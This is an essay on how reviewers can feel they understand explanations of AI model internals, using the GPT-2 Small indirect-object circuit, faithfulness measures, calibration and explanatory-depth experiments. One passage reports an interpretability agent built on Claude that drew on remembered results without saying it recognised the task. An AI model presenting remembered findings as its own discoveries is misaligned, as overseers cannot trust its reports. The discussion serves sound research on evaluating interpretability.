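# Illusions of understanding when judging explanations of how AI models work inside

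## What an explanation of a model's internals claims, and what a reviewer must judge

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by its internal parts and the computations they perform. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) describe the work as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. The result is usually a mechanistic account, which uses text, diagrams and measurements to explain how particular parts of a model produce a particular behaviour. A reviewer is anyone who must decide whether to believe an account they did not produce, whether or not they are reviewing it for a journal.

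A reviewer can find an explanation clear and detailed, and feel they understand the mechanism, even though the model does something else. Finding out how often this happens requires studying people as much as networks, but the first step is to establish what an explanation contains.

### Activity, features and circuits

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations. Training sets its parameters, which then stay fixed. A language model turns each word or word fragment (a token) in its input into a list of numbers, revises these lists layer by layer, and then assigns a probability to every possible next token. The intermediate numbers, called activations, are the model's internal activity and change with every input.

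Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use a design known to engineers as the transformer, in which each layer has two sorts of component. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the numbers at a single position. Each component adds its result to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the general formula; for the total after three layers it comes to

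h₃ = h₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + Attn₃ + MLP₃

where h₀ stands for the numbers that encode the input. Because the total is a sum, researchers can ask how much any one component put in. They can also read every value exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number at will, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out. What they lack is a description that a person can follow.

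Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns of internal activity that each represent one concept, such as the colour blue. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activity predict the concept and that changing this activity change the behaviour tied to the concept. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, observe that researchers also use "feature" for the thing a pattern stands for, so "a curve feature" can mean something inside the model or something in a picture. This ambiguity matters to a reviewer because finding a pattern takes different evidence from establishing what it stands for.

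A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break the model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Its training minimises the error in rebuilding the original activity plus a penalty on the total activity of the features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that many different sets of features can score about equally well on that objective, so a good score does not establish that the model itself uses the features the autoencoder found.

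A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that researchers say carries out one task. They often use activation patching to test whether a part matters. They run the model on one input, replace that part's activity with its activity from another input, and see whether the output changes.

### How GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary"

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which set out to explain how GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 generated sentences of this kind. That measure compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at roughly 80%,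 so even the model's performance on the task being explained depends on who measures it.

Wang and colleagues proposed that the model finds the names, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. They assigned each step to a class of attention heads.

- *Duplicate token heads* operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and record its position.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S for the subject, John) operate at the last word, "to". They pick up that record and turn the next class of heads away from "John".
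- *Name mover heads*, also at the last word, attend to the earlier names, by now mostly to "Mary", and copy what they attend to into the output.

The circuit has four more classes of heads, for a total of 26 heads in seven classes. Induction heads also detect the repeated name, but by a different method that uses information from previous token heads. Negative name mover heads make the right answer less likely, which the team speculated is a hedge against mistakes. Backup name mover heads take over the copying when the ordinary name movers are disabled.

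The team found these heads by working backwards from the output. They used a refinement of activation patching that replaces a head's contribution only along chosen routes. The replacement activity came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the answer. Disrupting heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer number, then head number) sharply reduced the model's preference for "Mary", while disrupting 10.7 and 11.10 increased it. To check that the first three copy names, the team calculated what each would output if it attended perfectly to a given name. The name was among the top five predictions in more than 95% of samples, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

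They then discovered the backup heads when they knocked out all the name movers at once and the preference for "Mary" fell by only 5%.

The team measured the model's preference as the gap between its raw scores for the two names, which averaged 3.56. To test the finished circuit, they replaced the activity of everything outside it with its average. The gap shrank by 0.46, so the circuit on its own kept 87% of the full model's performance. In a harder test, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the remaining gaps. The two agreed well for random removals, but when the team searched for the worst cases, they differed by as much as 3.09, most of the original gap. The team reported this failure, and also that they had not explained the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed.

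Researchers still use the circuit as a test case. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) takes the circuit as given, but lists head 10.7, one of the negative name movers, as a "copy-suppression head", the role that later researchers gave it. The head is still counted as part of the circuit, but the description of what it does has changed.

### Four claims in one account

An account like this bundles together claims that need different evidence. Take the sentence "the name mover heads copy 'Mary' to the output".

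One claim in the explanation is that a particular part of the model contains the information. The usual test is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a piece of information from the model's activations. If a probe could tell from the activations at the last word which name had occurred twice, that would establish that the information is there, but the model might still not use it.

A claim about effect is the stronger claim that the part changes the output. Patching tests this directly, but only for the prompts and the kind of replacement that the researchers chose. Wang and colleagues, for example, substituted average activity because setting heads to zero gave noisy results. A part can also affect the output without being indispensable or the only part that could do the work, as Joshi and colleagues stress and the backup heads illustrate.

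The role that an explanation gives a head must also be judged separately, because a head can affect the answer without doing what its name suggests, or can do it only some of the time. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, rechecked a head in another small model that earlier researchers had classed as a previous token head. Over 150 passages of ordinary text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42% of cases. It is debatable whether that justifies the label, but a reviewer who saw only the label would not know this.

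Completeness is the hardest claim to test. Wang and colleagues illustrate why by imagining a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to do the task. An explanation that described only one would account for the model's behaviour but leave out half of the mechanism. A circuit of 26 heads has too many combinations to check them all, so the team had to sample and search among them.

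A writer could use the same sentence about name movers after any one of these tests or after all of them. The 2022 paper is a mild example. Its summary states as plain fact both that duplicate token heads identify repeated tokens and that name mover heads output the remaining name. The claim about name mover heads is backed by the copying test, and the claim about duplicate token heads by patching results and a check of attention patterns on random text. The team also wanted to examine the duplicate token heads' parameters, but they explain in a later paragraph that they ran out of time. Someone who reads only the summary has no reason to trust one claim more than the other.

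The GPT-2 paper is very candid, but the problem extends well beyond it. Joshi and colleagues judged that about half of 186 claims in the literature could be read as stronger than their methods support. Good scores do not show that an explanation is correct either. Lin and Liu (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that a description can agree with the model on every measure without identifying the cause of the behaviour.

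### Plausibility and faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a plausible but unfaithful explanation given to someone who must act on it, such as a judge considering a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

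They also warn against taking usefulness as a sign of faithfulness. Imagine a system that is supposed to highlight the words behind each of a model's decisions, but instead highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights had anything to do with how the model decided.

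Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this that human judgement should play no part in evaluating faithfulness. People who could tell by looking whether an explanation is faithful would already understand the model and need no explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. This seems right about a reader's impression of an explanation, but less clearly right about a reader's assessment of experiments. A reviewer who cannot see what GPT-2 Small computes can still ask what the patching results would have been if the explanation were false. However, the two judgements are hard to separate because one person makes both while reading the same document. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) also treats persuasiveness as an incentive of the explainer, which gives authors a reason to cultivate a good impression.

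Jacovi and Goldberg proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simplifies and will fail somewhere. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a formal version for mechanistic explanations, which imply certain intermediate activations at each layer of the model. Such an explanation is *explanatorily faithful*, over some range of inputs, to the extent that those activations closely match the model's actual ones. They contrast this with behavioural faithfulness, which requires only that the explanation and the model give the same outputs. The 87% for the GPT-2 circuit measures behavioural faithfulness, although the 2022 paper just calls it "faithfulness". A reviewer who takes the word in its broader sense will credit the explanation with more than was measured.

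The formal definition is hard to meet because an explanation must be specific enough to imply activations, and "discard any name that occurs twice" is not specific enough on its own. The definition also assumes that a network contains one true explanation for an account to match, which is disputed. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts, and think the right level of description depends on what the researcher wants to know. If they are right, two different accounts of the same behaviour might both be faithful, but an account would still be unfaithful if the heads in it did not behave as described. In practice, researchers use indirect measures, whose results can differ between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes checking faithfulness as an open problem.

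### Who has to judge

Peer reviewers have to judge these explanations; the GPT-2 paper, for example, appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Safety teams have to judge them too, and their mistakes can have more serious consequences. Barez and colleagues think mechanistic methods are most needed for finding intentions that a model's outputs conceal, verifying that a model lacks some capability, and providing guarantees that must hold beyond tested inputs. In these situations, the model's observable behaviour is also least likely to reveal that an explanation is bad.

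People who check research done by AI systems are a newer group of reviewers. In September 2026, Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that, by Anthropic's own measure, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, "leads" means that the model takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result, while a human mainly reviews and approves. The figure covers all of the company's AI research, and the share that is interpretability is unknown.

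AI systems can write mechanistic accounts. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran its own experiments on six published circuit analyses and produced explanations competitive with the experts'. When they then asked Claude about the GPT-2 circuit without letting it run experiments, it recited the heads and their roles from memory. The agent did not rely on memory alone, since its explanations got much worse once the team had scrambled its experimental results heavily enough. But it never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations avoided the original paper's terms, so a reader could not easily tell from the wording what it had remembered and what it had discovered.

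All these reviewers first judge from the text whether an explanation is plausible, then have to infer whether it is faithful from whatever evidence comes with it. Some automated methods even produce high-scoring explanations of random structure, where there is no mechanism to find. So it matters whether a coherent, detailed explanation raises a reviewer's confidence regardless of whether it is correct.

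## What counts as an illusion of understanding

A person has an illusion of understanding when they believe they understand something better than they do. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) class such illusions as metacognitive errors, which are errors in how people judge their own thinking. A reviewer has an illusion if they overestimate how well they understand the way GPT-2 Small arrives at "Mary", but not if they know which parts they don't understand, however large those parts are.

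Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) use the term more loosely in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, the fullest recent discussion. They use "understanding" to mean roughly a person's account of what causes something, and "explanation" to mean how that person conveys it to others. They keep these meanings vague on purpose, because readers will use the words differently anyway. They argue that scientists' understanding is rarely if ever complete and that scientists mostly believe they understand more than they do. They support this with examples, many of them puzzles in statistics, and report no new experiments on scientists.

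Several commentators objected to the vagueness. Kellen and Spektor (2026), in *Scientific Misunderstanding*, found no difference in the essay between having an illusion and being wrong. Messeri and Crockett's definition does distinguish the two. If a reviewer believes that a certain head copies names and it doesn't, they are wrong about the model. The illusion is a further belief about themselves, that they now understand the model. The two are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

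Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, ask whether an illusion is a departure from the true explanation or from the true level of uncertainty. For most models nobody has the true explanation, but a reviewer can still judge how much confidence the evidence justifies. The two standards can lead to different conclusions. For example, a reviewer who doubts a correct account because its experiments were weak has failed to recognize the true explanation but may have judged the uncertainty well.

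### Nine forms and four errors

Shiffrin and colleagues list nine forms of illusion, which they say overlap. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to reviewing a mechanistic account.

| Form of illusion | How it could affect a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Thinking we understand something in more detail than we do | Feeling able to explain the GPT-2 circuit, but not being able to say what the S-inhibition heads are for |
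| Thinking the best experts fully understand what we don't | Skipping the hard parts because the research team must have got them right |
| Understanding something other than what we set out to understand | Knowing which heads matter and taking this for knowing what they compute |
| Feeling insight from a simple statement, even a tautology | Accepting that a model copies names "because of its name-copying heads" |
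| Thinking we know the cause because a model or procedure predicts well | Treating a high score for matching the model's behaviour as proof of the mechanism |
| Thinking a causal link is stronger because we are attending to it | Crediting the heads in the diagram and forgetting the MLPs |
| Thinking we can describe causes simply | Remembering "discard the repeated name" and forgetting the other classes of heads |
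| An explainer's belief that the audience has understood | None directly, since this is the author's illusion |
| An audience's belief that the explainer understands well and that the explanation is correct and complete | Believing all of this after one clear read |

A reviewer is therefore exposed to eight of the nine. The last combines the beliefs that the account is correct, that it is complete, and that its author understands the model, any of which can be false on its own. The reviewer can also be wrong about their own understanding, which makes four possible errors that need different remedies.

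A reviewer can overestimate their own understanding of an explanation even when the explanation is correct. Shiffrin and colleagues give an example from Rozenblit and Keil's 2002 experiments, in which someone is surprised to find that they can't explain how a toilet works. Trying to explain something is often enough to expose the error.

Believing a false account is a mistake about the model, and accurate predictions can encourage it. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton correctly worked out which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. He then explained why, but his explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Anyone who had checked only the answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation. Kellen and Spektor think Shiffrin and colleagues make too much of this, because a first attempt at an explanation is often wrong and people then repair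 it. That seems fair to Newton, but a reviewer who sees only the first attempt still needs to know whether anyone has tested the explanation on variants of the problem.

A reader can mistake a partial account for a complete one even when everything in it is true. The GPT-2 team said that they had not explained the MLPs, so a reader who took the circuit for the whole mechanism would have made this mistake despite the team's disclosure. *Don't forget the world outside the lab* (Bachmann, van Maanen and colleagues, 2026) describes researchers' related habit of overestimating how far their results hold outside the conditions of the experiment. A circuit found using sentences of one pattern may explain little about how the model handles names in a novel.

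The remaining error is mistakenly believing that the author understands. Shiffrin and colleagues claim that readers, including reviewers and editors, rarely take the time to understand a complicated statistical procedure and instead assume that the authors used it correctly. They accept that science could not proceed without such trust. But clear writing is a poor reason for it. They suggest that readers sometimes find an explanation clearer when its author only partly understands the subject, as is probably the case with science journalists. Clear writing is even weaker evidence of understanding when an AI system writes a fluent mechanistic account partly from memory, as Haklay and colleagues' agent might have done.

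Readers who trust an author can also overestimate their own understanding. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people said they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it well, though they had no basis for saying so.

### When a partial account is enough

If every scientific explanation is incomplete, as Shiffrin and colleagues hold, then calling an account partial is not much of a criticism. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, argue that the criticism is fair only when an account's scope does not match what someone wants to use it for. Researchers in their own field, text comprehension, once debated which inferences a reader must make to understand a text, and concluded that they could not answer the question without specifying the reader's goal. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, also doubts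 that incompleteness alone amounts to an illusion.

A reviewer therefore has to settle what the account is for before judging whether it is complete enough. The GPT-2 circuit is complete enough for a lecturer showing students how heads in different layers can work together. It would not be enough for a safety team that had to show a model had no other route to the same output, because a partial account can miss components such as the backup heads.

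A useful account can still be false, as Jacovi and Goldberg's random highlights illustrate. So a reviewer who judges accounts by their purpose has to ask whether that purpose requires the account to be true of the model, and for safety work it nearly always does.

Kellen and Spektor make a similar point about questions, using a puzzle that takes up much of the original essay. In 1967 the statistician Frederic Lord imagined a school that weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year. The boys' average weight does not change, and neither does the girls'. One statistician concludes that nothing has happened. Another compares boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys gained more.

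Shiffrin and colleagues side with the first statistician. If a boy and a girl weigh the same, he is probably light for a boy and she is probably heavy for a girl, and each will probably end the year closer to the average for their sex. Shiffrin and colleagues take the decades of expert disagreement that followed as a sign of how hard even simple statistics is to understand. Kellen and Spektor reply that both statisticians are right, since one compares the groups as they are and the other compares them as if they had started with the same mix of weights.

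Interpretability researchers can disagree in the same way. Two teams could report different effects for the same head and both be correct if one sets the head's activity to zero and the other replaces it with its average, because the two methods measure the head's contribution against different baselines. Kellen and Spektor recommend asking which step between theory and data has failed, instead of how close an account is to the truth. For the GPT-2 circuit, that step might be the claim about effect, role or completeness.

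They also deny that more mechanistic detail makes an explanation deeper. Describing the molecules involved in a butterfly's navigation is different from explaining how the butterfly navigates. Similarly, a longer list of attention heads does not necessarily help a reader understand how the model chooses a name.

### A false explanation, perfectly understood

Suppose someone proposes a different mechanism for GPT-2 Small, in which the name mover heads copy both names to the last position and later heads then subtract whichever name occurred twice. This conflicts with Wang and colleagues' finding that the name movers already attend mostly to "Mary". But it gives the same answer as their explanation for every sentence of this kind.

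A careful reader could learn the false version thoroughly. They could draw the diagram, teach it to a colleague and predict which name the model would prefer in a new sentence. Asking them to explain it step by step would reveal no gap in their knowledge of it. Shiffrin and colleagues use *comprehension* to mean how well someone understands what an author has communicated, and *understanding* to mean how well they understand the process itself. By these definitions, the reader fully comprehends the false version but understands very little about how the model works.

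The reader has an illusion if they conclude that they now understand GPT-2 Small, but not if they think only that the account is clear and want to see where the name movers attend before believing it. A reader who believed the account because of careful but misleading measurements would also fit the definition, though their confidence might have been reasonable given the evidence. Confidence that comes from how easy the account was to follow is more worrying, because following it would have felt the same whether or not it was true.

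Myers and Chater (2026), in *Is the "Theory-theory" of Understanding a Mistake?*, would deny that this reader has acquired any kind of understanding by storing a theory in their head. They think people understand a subject to the extent that they can answer sustained questioning about it and handle new cases, which in many sciences means showing what they can do in a laboratory. Theories are public objects that people build and consult, and can be far more coherent than anything in a single mind.

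On this view, a reviewer's feeling of understanding matters much less than what they can predict, so the choice of questions is crucial. Asking for the model's output on new sentences would never reveal the mistake of a reader who believed the false account, but asking about the model's internals would. Because that account has the later heads do the subtracting, the reader would wrongly predict that the name movers attend to both names and that disabling the later heads brings "John" back. Newton's explanation of the dice had the same weakness as the false account.

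### Illusions shared by a whole field

Messeri and Crockett consider research communities as well as individuals. Besides the illusion of explanatory depth, they describe an *illusion of exploratory breadth*, in which scientists think they are exploring every testable hypothesis but are exploring only those they can test with their tools. They also describe an *illusion of objectivity*, in which scientists think an AI tool has no point of view, or represents all of them, even though it reflects its training data and its developers. They expect both illusions to accompany what they call scientific monocultures, in which one set of methods or viewpoints crowds out the others.

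They were writing about scientists who use AI tools, including tools for peer review, and they present the monocultures as a risk rather than something they have measured. But the argument applies readily to interpretability. If nearly everyone looked for features with sparse autoencoders, the literature would mainly describe the kinds of structure that sparse autoencoders can find. Even if reviewers judged every submitted account correctly, the field could still have a mistaken picture of how models work, because nobody had submitted accounts of the other kinds of structure.

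Messeri and Crockett recommend more varied research teams, as do Haaf and colleagues. Haaf and colleagues also warn that a team can end up leaving the understanding to a few members. They don't expect everyone to be able to build every tool from scratch, but they do expect users to know the assumptions and limits of the tools they use. By this standard, a reviewer doesn't have to be able to program activation patching but must know why the choice of replacement activity matters.

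### Three reviewers and 100 accounts

Illusions of understanding concern confidence, which can go wrong in two separate ways. For example, three reviewers might each read the same 100 mechanistic accounts, 50 of them correct, and state how likely each one is to be correct.

| Reviewer | Confidence in the 50 correct accounts | Confidence in the 50 incorrect accounts | Average confidence | Overconfidence | Area under the curve |
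|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 30 points | 0.5 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 80% | 30 points | 1.0 |
| C | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points | 0.5 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of judgements that are right. A and B are equally overconfident on average, because both average 80% confidence when only half of the accounts are correct. C is perfectly calibrated. Discrimination is the degree to which a reviewer is more confident in correct accounts than in incorrect ones, and only B shows any. Despite C's calibration, an editor could choose which accounts to publish just as well by tossing a coin as by relying on C's confidence.

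B's ratings are still poorly calibrated, as all of the accounts B rated at 90% were correct and none of those B rated at 70% were. But an editor who knew B's record could accept the first group, reject the second and never make a mistake. The only way to correct A's overconfidence would be to lower every rating to 50%, which would make A's ratings the same as C's.

Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, warn that researchers often conflate these two properties. A simple correlation between confidence and accuracy does not separate them cleanly, because a general habit of giving high or low ratings can change the result. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a standard measure that avoids this problem. Each possible cut-off gives one point on the curve. If the reviewer accepted every account rated at or above that cut-off, the point shows the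 share of correct accounts they would accept against the share of incorrect ones.

With a cut-off of 90%, B accepts all the correct accounts and none of the incorrect ones. With a cut-off of 70%, B accepts everything. B's curve therefore runs straight up the left side of the graph and along the top, and the area beneath it is 1. A and C accept either everything or nothing at every cut-off, which gives a diagonal line and an area of 0.5, the value for chance.

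The area also has a simpler meaning. There are 50 × 50 = 2,500 ways to pair a correct account with an incorrect one. The area is the share of pairs in which the reviewer is more confident in the correct account, with ties counting as half:

area = (pairs in the right order + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

B puts all 2,500 pairs in the right order, while A and C tie on all of them. Most real reviewers would presumably fall in between. One who gave 90% to 30 correct and 20 incorrect accounts, and 70% to the rest, would be exactly as overconfident as A and B, but would have 900 pairs in the right order and 1,200 ties, for an area of 0.6.

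Fleming and Lau mainly discuss a variant of this curve that compares people's confidence in their own answers when they are right and when they are wrong. The two versions give the same result for A and B, because both reviewers think every account is more likely to be correct than not. They give different results for someone who is 90% sure that an account is false, because that person has low confidence in the account but high confidence in their own judgement.

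If confidence is unrelated to correctness, discrimination is zero. This is a much stronger claim than that reviewers are overconfident, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other. If polished writing added 10 points to B's confidence in every account, B would give 100% to the correct accounts and 80% to the incorrect ones. B would be more overconfident, but the area would still be 1. If polish instead added 30 points to the incorrect accounts alone, B would rate them above all the correct ones and the area would fall to 0. So it matters whether false accounts tend to be more persuasive than true ones, as well as whether persuasive writing raises confidence at all.

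To measure discrimination, researchers need accounts they already know to be correct or incorrect, and a rule for scoring those that are true but partial. The result depends on which accounts they choose. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one. Reviewers who can spot crude fabrications might do no better than chance on false accounts that competent researchers wrote in good faith.

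## The illusion of explanatory depth

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to rate their understanding of a mechanism higher before trying to explain it than after. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University described it in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), using everyday devices such as zippers and can openers. Their participants were not reviewing research. Whether the illusion also affects people reviewing an explanation of how an AI model works inside depends on what causes it, and on whether it changes what people believe as well as how much they think they know.

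### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil began by teaching participants to use a scale from 1 to 7. The training example was a crossbow, with pictures of what someone could explain at levels 1, 4 and 7, as Wilson describes in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out what came next:

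1. Participants rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items.
2. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of the items, saying how each step caused the next.
3. They answered a question about each of the four that required them to understand the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.

Participants re-rated their understanding after each of the last three stages. The rating they gave right after trying to explain the device in writing is the most informative, because they had not yet learned anything new about it.

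The ratings fell. Johnson and colleagues later used data from two of the studies to calculate the size of the drop, which Gaviria and Corredor give as d = 0.49. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average ratings divided by their standard deviation, which measures how spread out the ratings are. If the standard deviation were 1.6 points, the drop would be about 0.8 points on the 7-point scale. Warning people that they would be tested made the drop smaller but did not remove it, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Skeptophilia's blog post *the illusion of understanding* (2015).

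Rozenblit and Keil also used this method to test knowledge of facts such as the names of capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, and the plots of films. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) report in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing* that the illusion was absent for procedures and much weaker for facts and plots. This suggests that people are not simply overconfident about everything. If they were, their ratings for capital cities should have fallen as far as their ratings for zippers.

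Later researchers have found the basic effect many times. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied it in children from kindergarten to fourth grade. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 participants in total. They expected feeling powerful to strengthen the illusion, but it made little difference.

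The contrast with other kinds of knowledge is less secure. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, reports an illusion for familiar film plots, contrary to the 2002 result, but confirms that common procedures produce none. Oddly, the illusion disappeared altogether when procedures were among the items in an experiment that had otherwise produced it.

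### Why a circuit diagram might feel clearer than it is

In *Folkscience*, Keil (2003) attributes the illusion to properties of explanatory understanding that other forms of knowledge lack. Suppose a reviewer looks at a diagram of the GPT-2 circuit, with a labelled box for each class of attention heads and arrows showing which classes influence which.

People might mistake knowing what the parts do for knowing how they do it. Most people know what a can opener is for and how to use one, and may rely on that knowledge when asked how it works. The labels in the diagram can lead to the same mistake, because "name mover" and "S-inhibition" describe what the heads do. A reviewer can learn from the label that S-inhibition heads turn the name movers away from "John" without knowing how one head changes where another attends.

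Several experiments suggest that people do confuse a thing's function with its mechanism. Alter and colleagues found a smaller illusion when they asked people how well they understood the way a pen's parts enable it to work, instead of how a pen works. When another team asked people about political policies, explaining how a policy would work lowered people's ratings of their understanding, but listing reasons for it did not. Rozenblit and Keil thought the confusion was only a small factor, because they also found the illusion for earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with a mechanism. The difference in the illusion between these phenomena and devices fell just short of statistical significance.

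Seeing a mechanism's parts may also make it feel familiar. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with a larger share of visible parts. However, Zemla and Corral (2024) point out in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* that devices with mostly visible parts tend to have fewer parts and may really be easier to understand. A circuit diagram shows every part it mentions but leaves out the MLPs and the parameters inside each head.

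Explanations also have no obvious end point. Someone asked for the capital of France either gives a name or doesn't, and someone cooking pasta knows when they have finished. But an explanation of a circuit could stop at the classes of heads, or go on to individual heads, to the parameters that determine where each head attends, and to how training produced those parameters. A reviewer with no stopping point in mind can feel that the explanation is complete at any of these levels.

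People may also count information they can easily look up as something they know, and Shiffrin and colleagues expect search engines and AI systems to strengthen this tendency. A reviewer has the whole explanation in front of them, so they could easily mistake being able to read it for knowing it.

One result suggests that a circuit diagram could lower people's sense of understanding rather than inflate it, though nobody in these experiments was reading one. Zemla and Corral showed 329 students pictures of 41 devices and asked how well they understood each one. Half the students saw each device whole, and half saw it opened up or taken apart. Those who saw the parts rated their understanding at 4.22 on average, compared with 5.37 for those who saw the whole device, and the difference went the same way for 40 of the 41 devices.

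The students may have rated themselves lower because the pictures made them think about mechanisms, or because they saw parts they did not recognise. To separate these explanations, Zemla and Corral ran a second experiment without pictures. Some students answered true-or-false questions about unrelated mechanisms, such as how scars heal, before rating each device. Their ratings averaged 4.84, compared with 5.10 for students who answered questions about what things are for and 5.11 for students who answered no questions. The questions about mechanisms therefore lowered ratings much less than the pictures had, and Zemla and Corral acknowledge that these questions may have been harder and made people doubt themselves.

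A page of unlabelled attention heads might make a reviewer feel ignorant, as a dismantled stapler does. But to make circuit diagrams understandable, authors leave out most of the model and label the remaining parts with their roles, so the reader sees something simpler than the real machinery. It is an open question whether a typical diagram makes readers feel more or less ignorant, and the answer may depend on whether they have seen many circuits or none.

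### Explaining one thing and doubting another

The usual interpretation of the illusion is that people try to explain how a zipper works, discover what they don't know about zippers, and lower their rating of how well they understand them. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this by having each participant rate their understanding of six items, explain one, and then re-rate all six, including the five they had not explained. In the second and third experiments, a comparison group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining an item.

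| Experiment | Drop for the item explained | Average drop for the items not explained | Average drop for people who explained nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six devices | 0.39 | 0.54 | No such group |
| 2: six devices | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| 3: devices, natural phenomena and economic issues | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

The drops are in points on the 7-point scale. People who tried to explain how a zipper works became less sure that they understood how helicopters work and, in the third experiment, even how snow forms. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better than explaining the thing itself, because the pattern varied from item to item.

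In the second experiment, ratings fell about half as much among people who had only copied text as they did for explained items. People often rate themselves higher the first time than the second, and they may also think harder the second time. Any estimate of the illusion made without such a comparison group would wrongly include this drop. Trying to explain something might also have changed what people took "understanding" to mean. To guard against this, the team told participants in the last two experiments, before both ratings, to judge whether they could describe the full chain of causes, and the ratings still fell.

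Wilson criticises the design because participants re-rated everything on a single page, which encouraged them to compare the item they had explained with the others. In her own experiment, students explained six devices, re-rating each one straight afterwards, and then re-rated six they had not explained. She expected ratings to drop less for the unexplained devices, but they dropped more. However, the unexplained devices always came last, after students had struggled through six explanations, and there was no group that explained nothing.

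These results raise the possibility that explaining makes people feel less knowledgeable in general, without showing them which things they don't understand. This might make a reviewer less overconfident, but it would not improve their discrimination.

Wilson's experiment also provides some evidence that the drop depends partly on how well people explained the device, and so is not entirely general. Research assistants counted the causal links (statements that one part acts on another) in each explanation. Ratings fell further after explanations with fewer links, and after explanations that participants themselves judged less complete.

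Regression to the mean is a rival explanation. Extreme ratings tend to be followed by more average ones, because chance is part of what made them extreme. Wilson says that nobody has tested this directly for the illusion. It could explain a drop among items that researchers chose for their high ratings. But it would raise low ratings as well as lower high ones, so on its own it should not change the average of a full set of ratings very much. In the first experiment by Meyers and colleagues, participants re-rated every device and the averages still fell, even though they started slightly below the middle of the scale.

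### Who is most prone to it

If the illusion comes from quick judgements, people with less capacity to reflect should show more of it. Gaviria and Corredor tested this with 255 students who rated their understanding of events in their country's history. Some had to remember patterns of dots and syllables and answer quickly. This extra mental work had no direct effect on the illusion. Whether people feel they ought to be able to explain the event also had no effect, although the same researchers had found one before. In an unplanned analysis, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, and those who reasoned more analytically showed a smaller one.

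Evidence is mixed on whether analytical thinkers are less prone to the illusion. Zemla and Corral gave participants a short test of whether they override a tempting wrong answer. People with higher scores rated their understanding lower in the picture experiment, but scores made no difference in the experiment with true-or-false questions. Neither result justifies assuming that careful thinkers are immune to the illusion.

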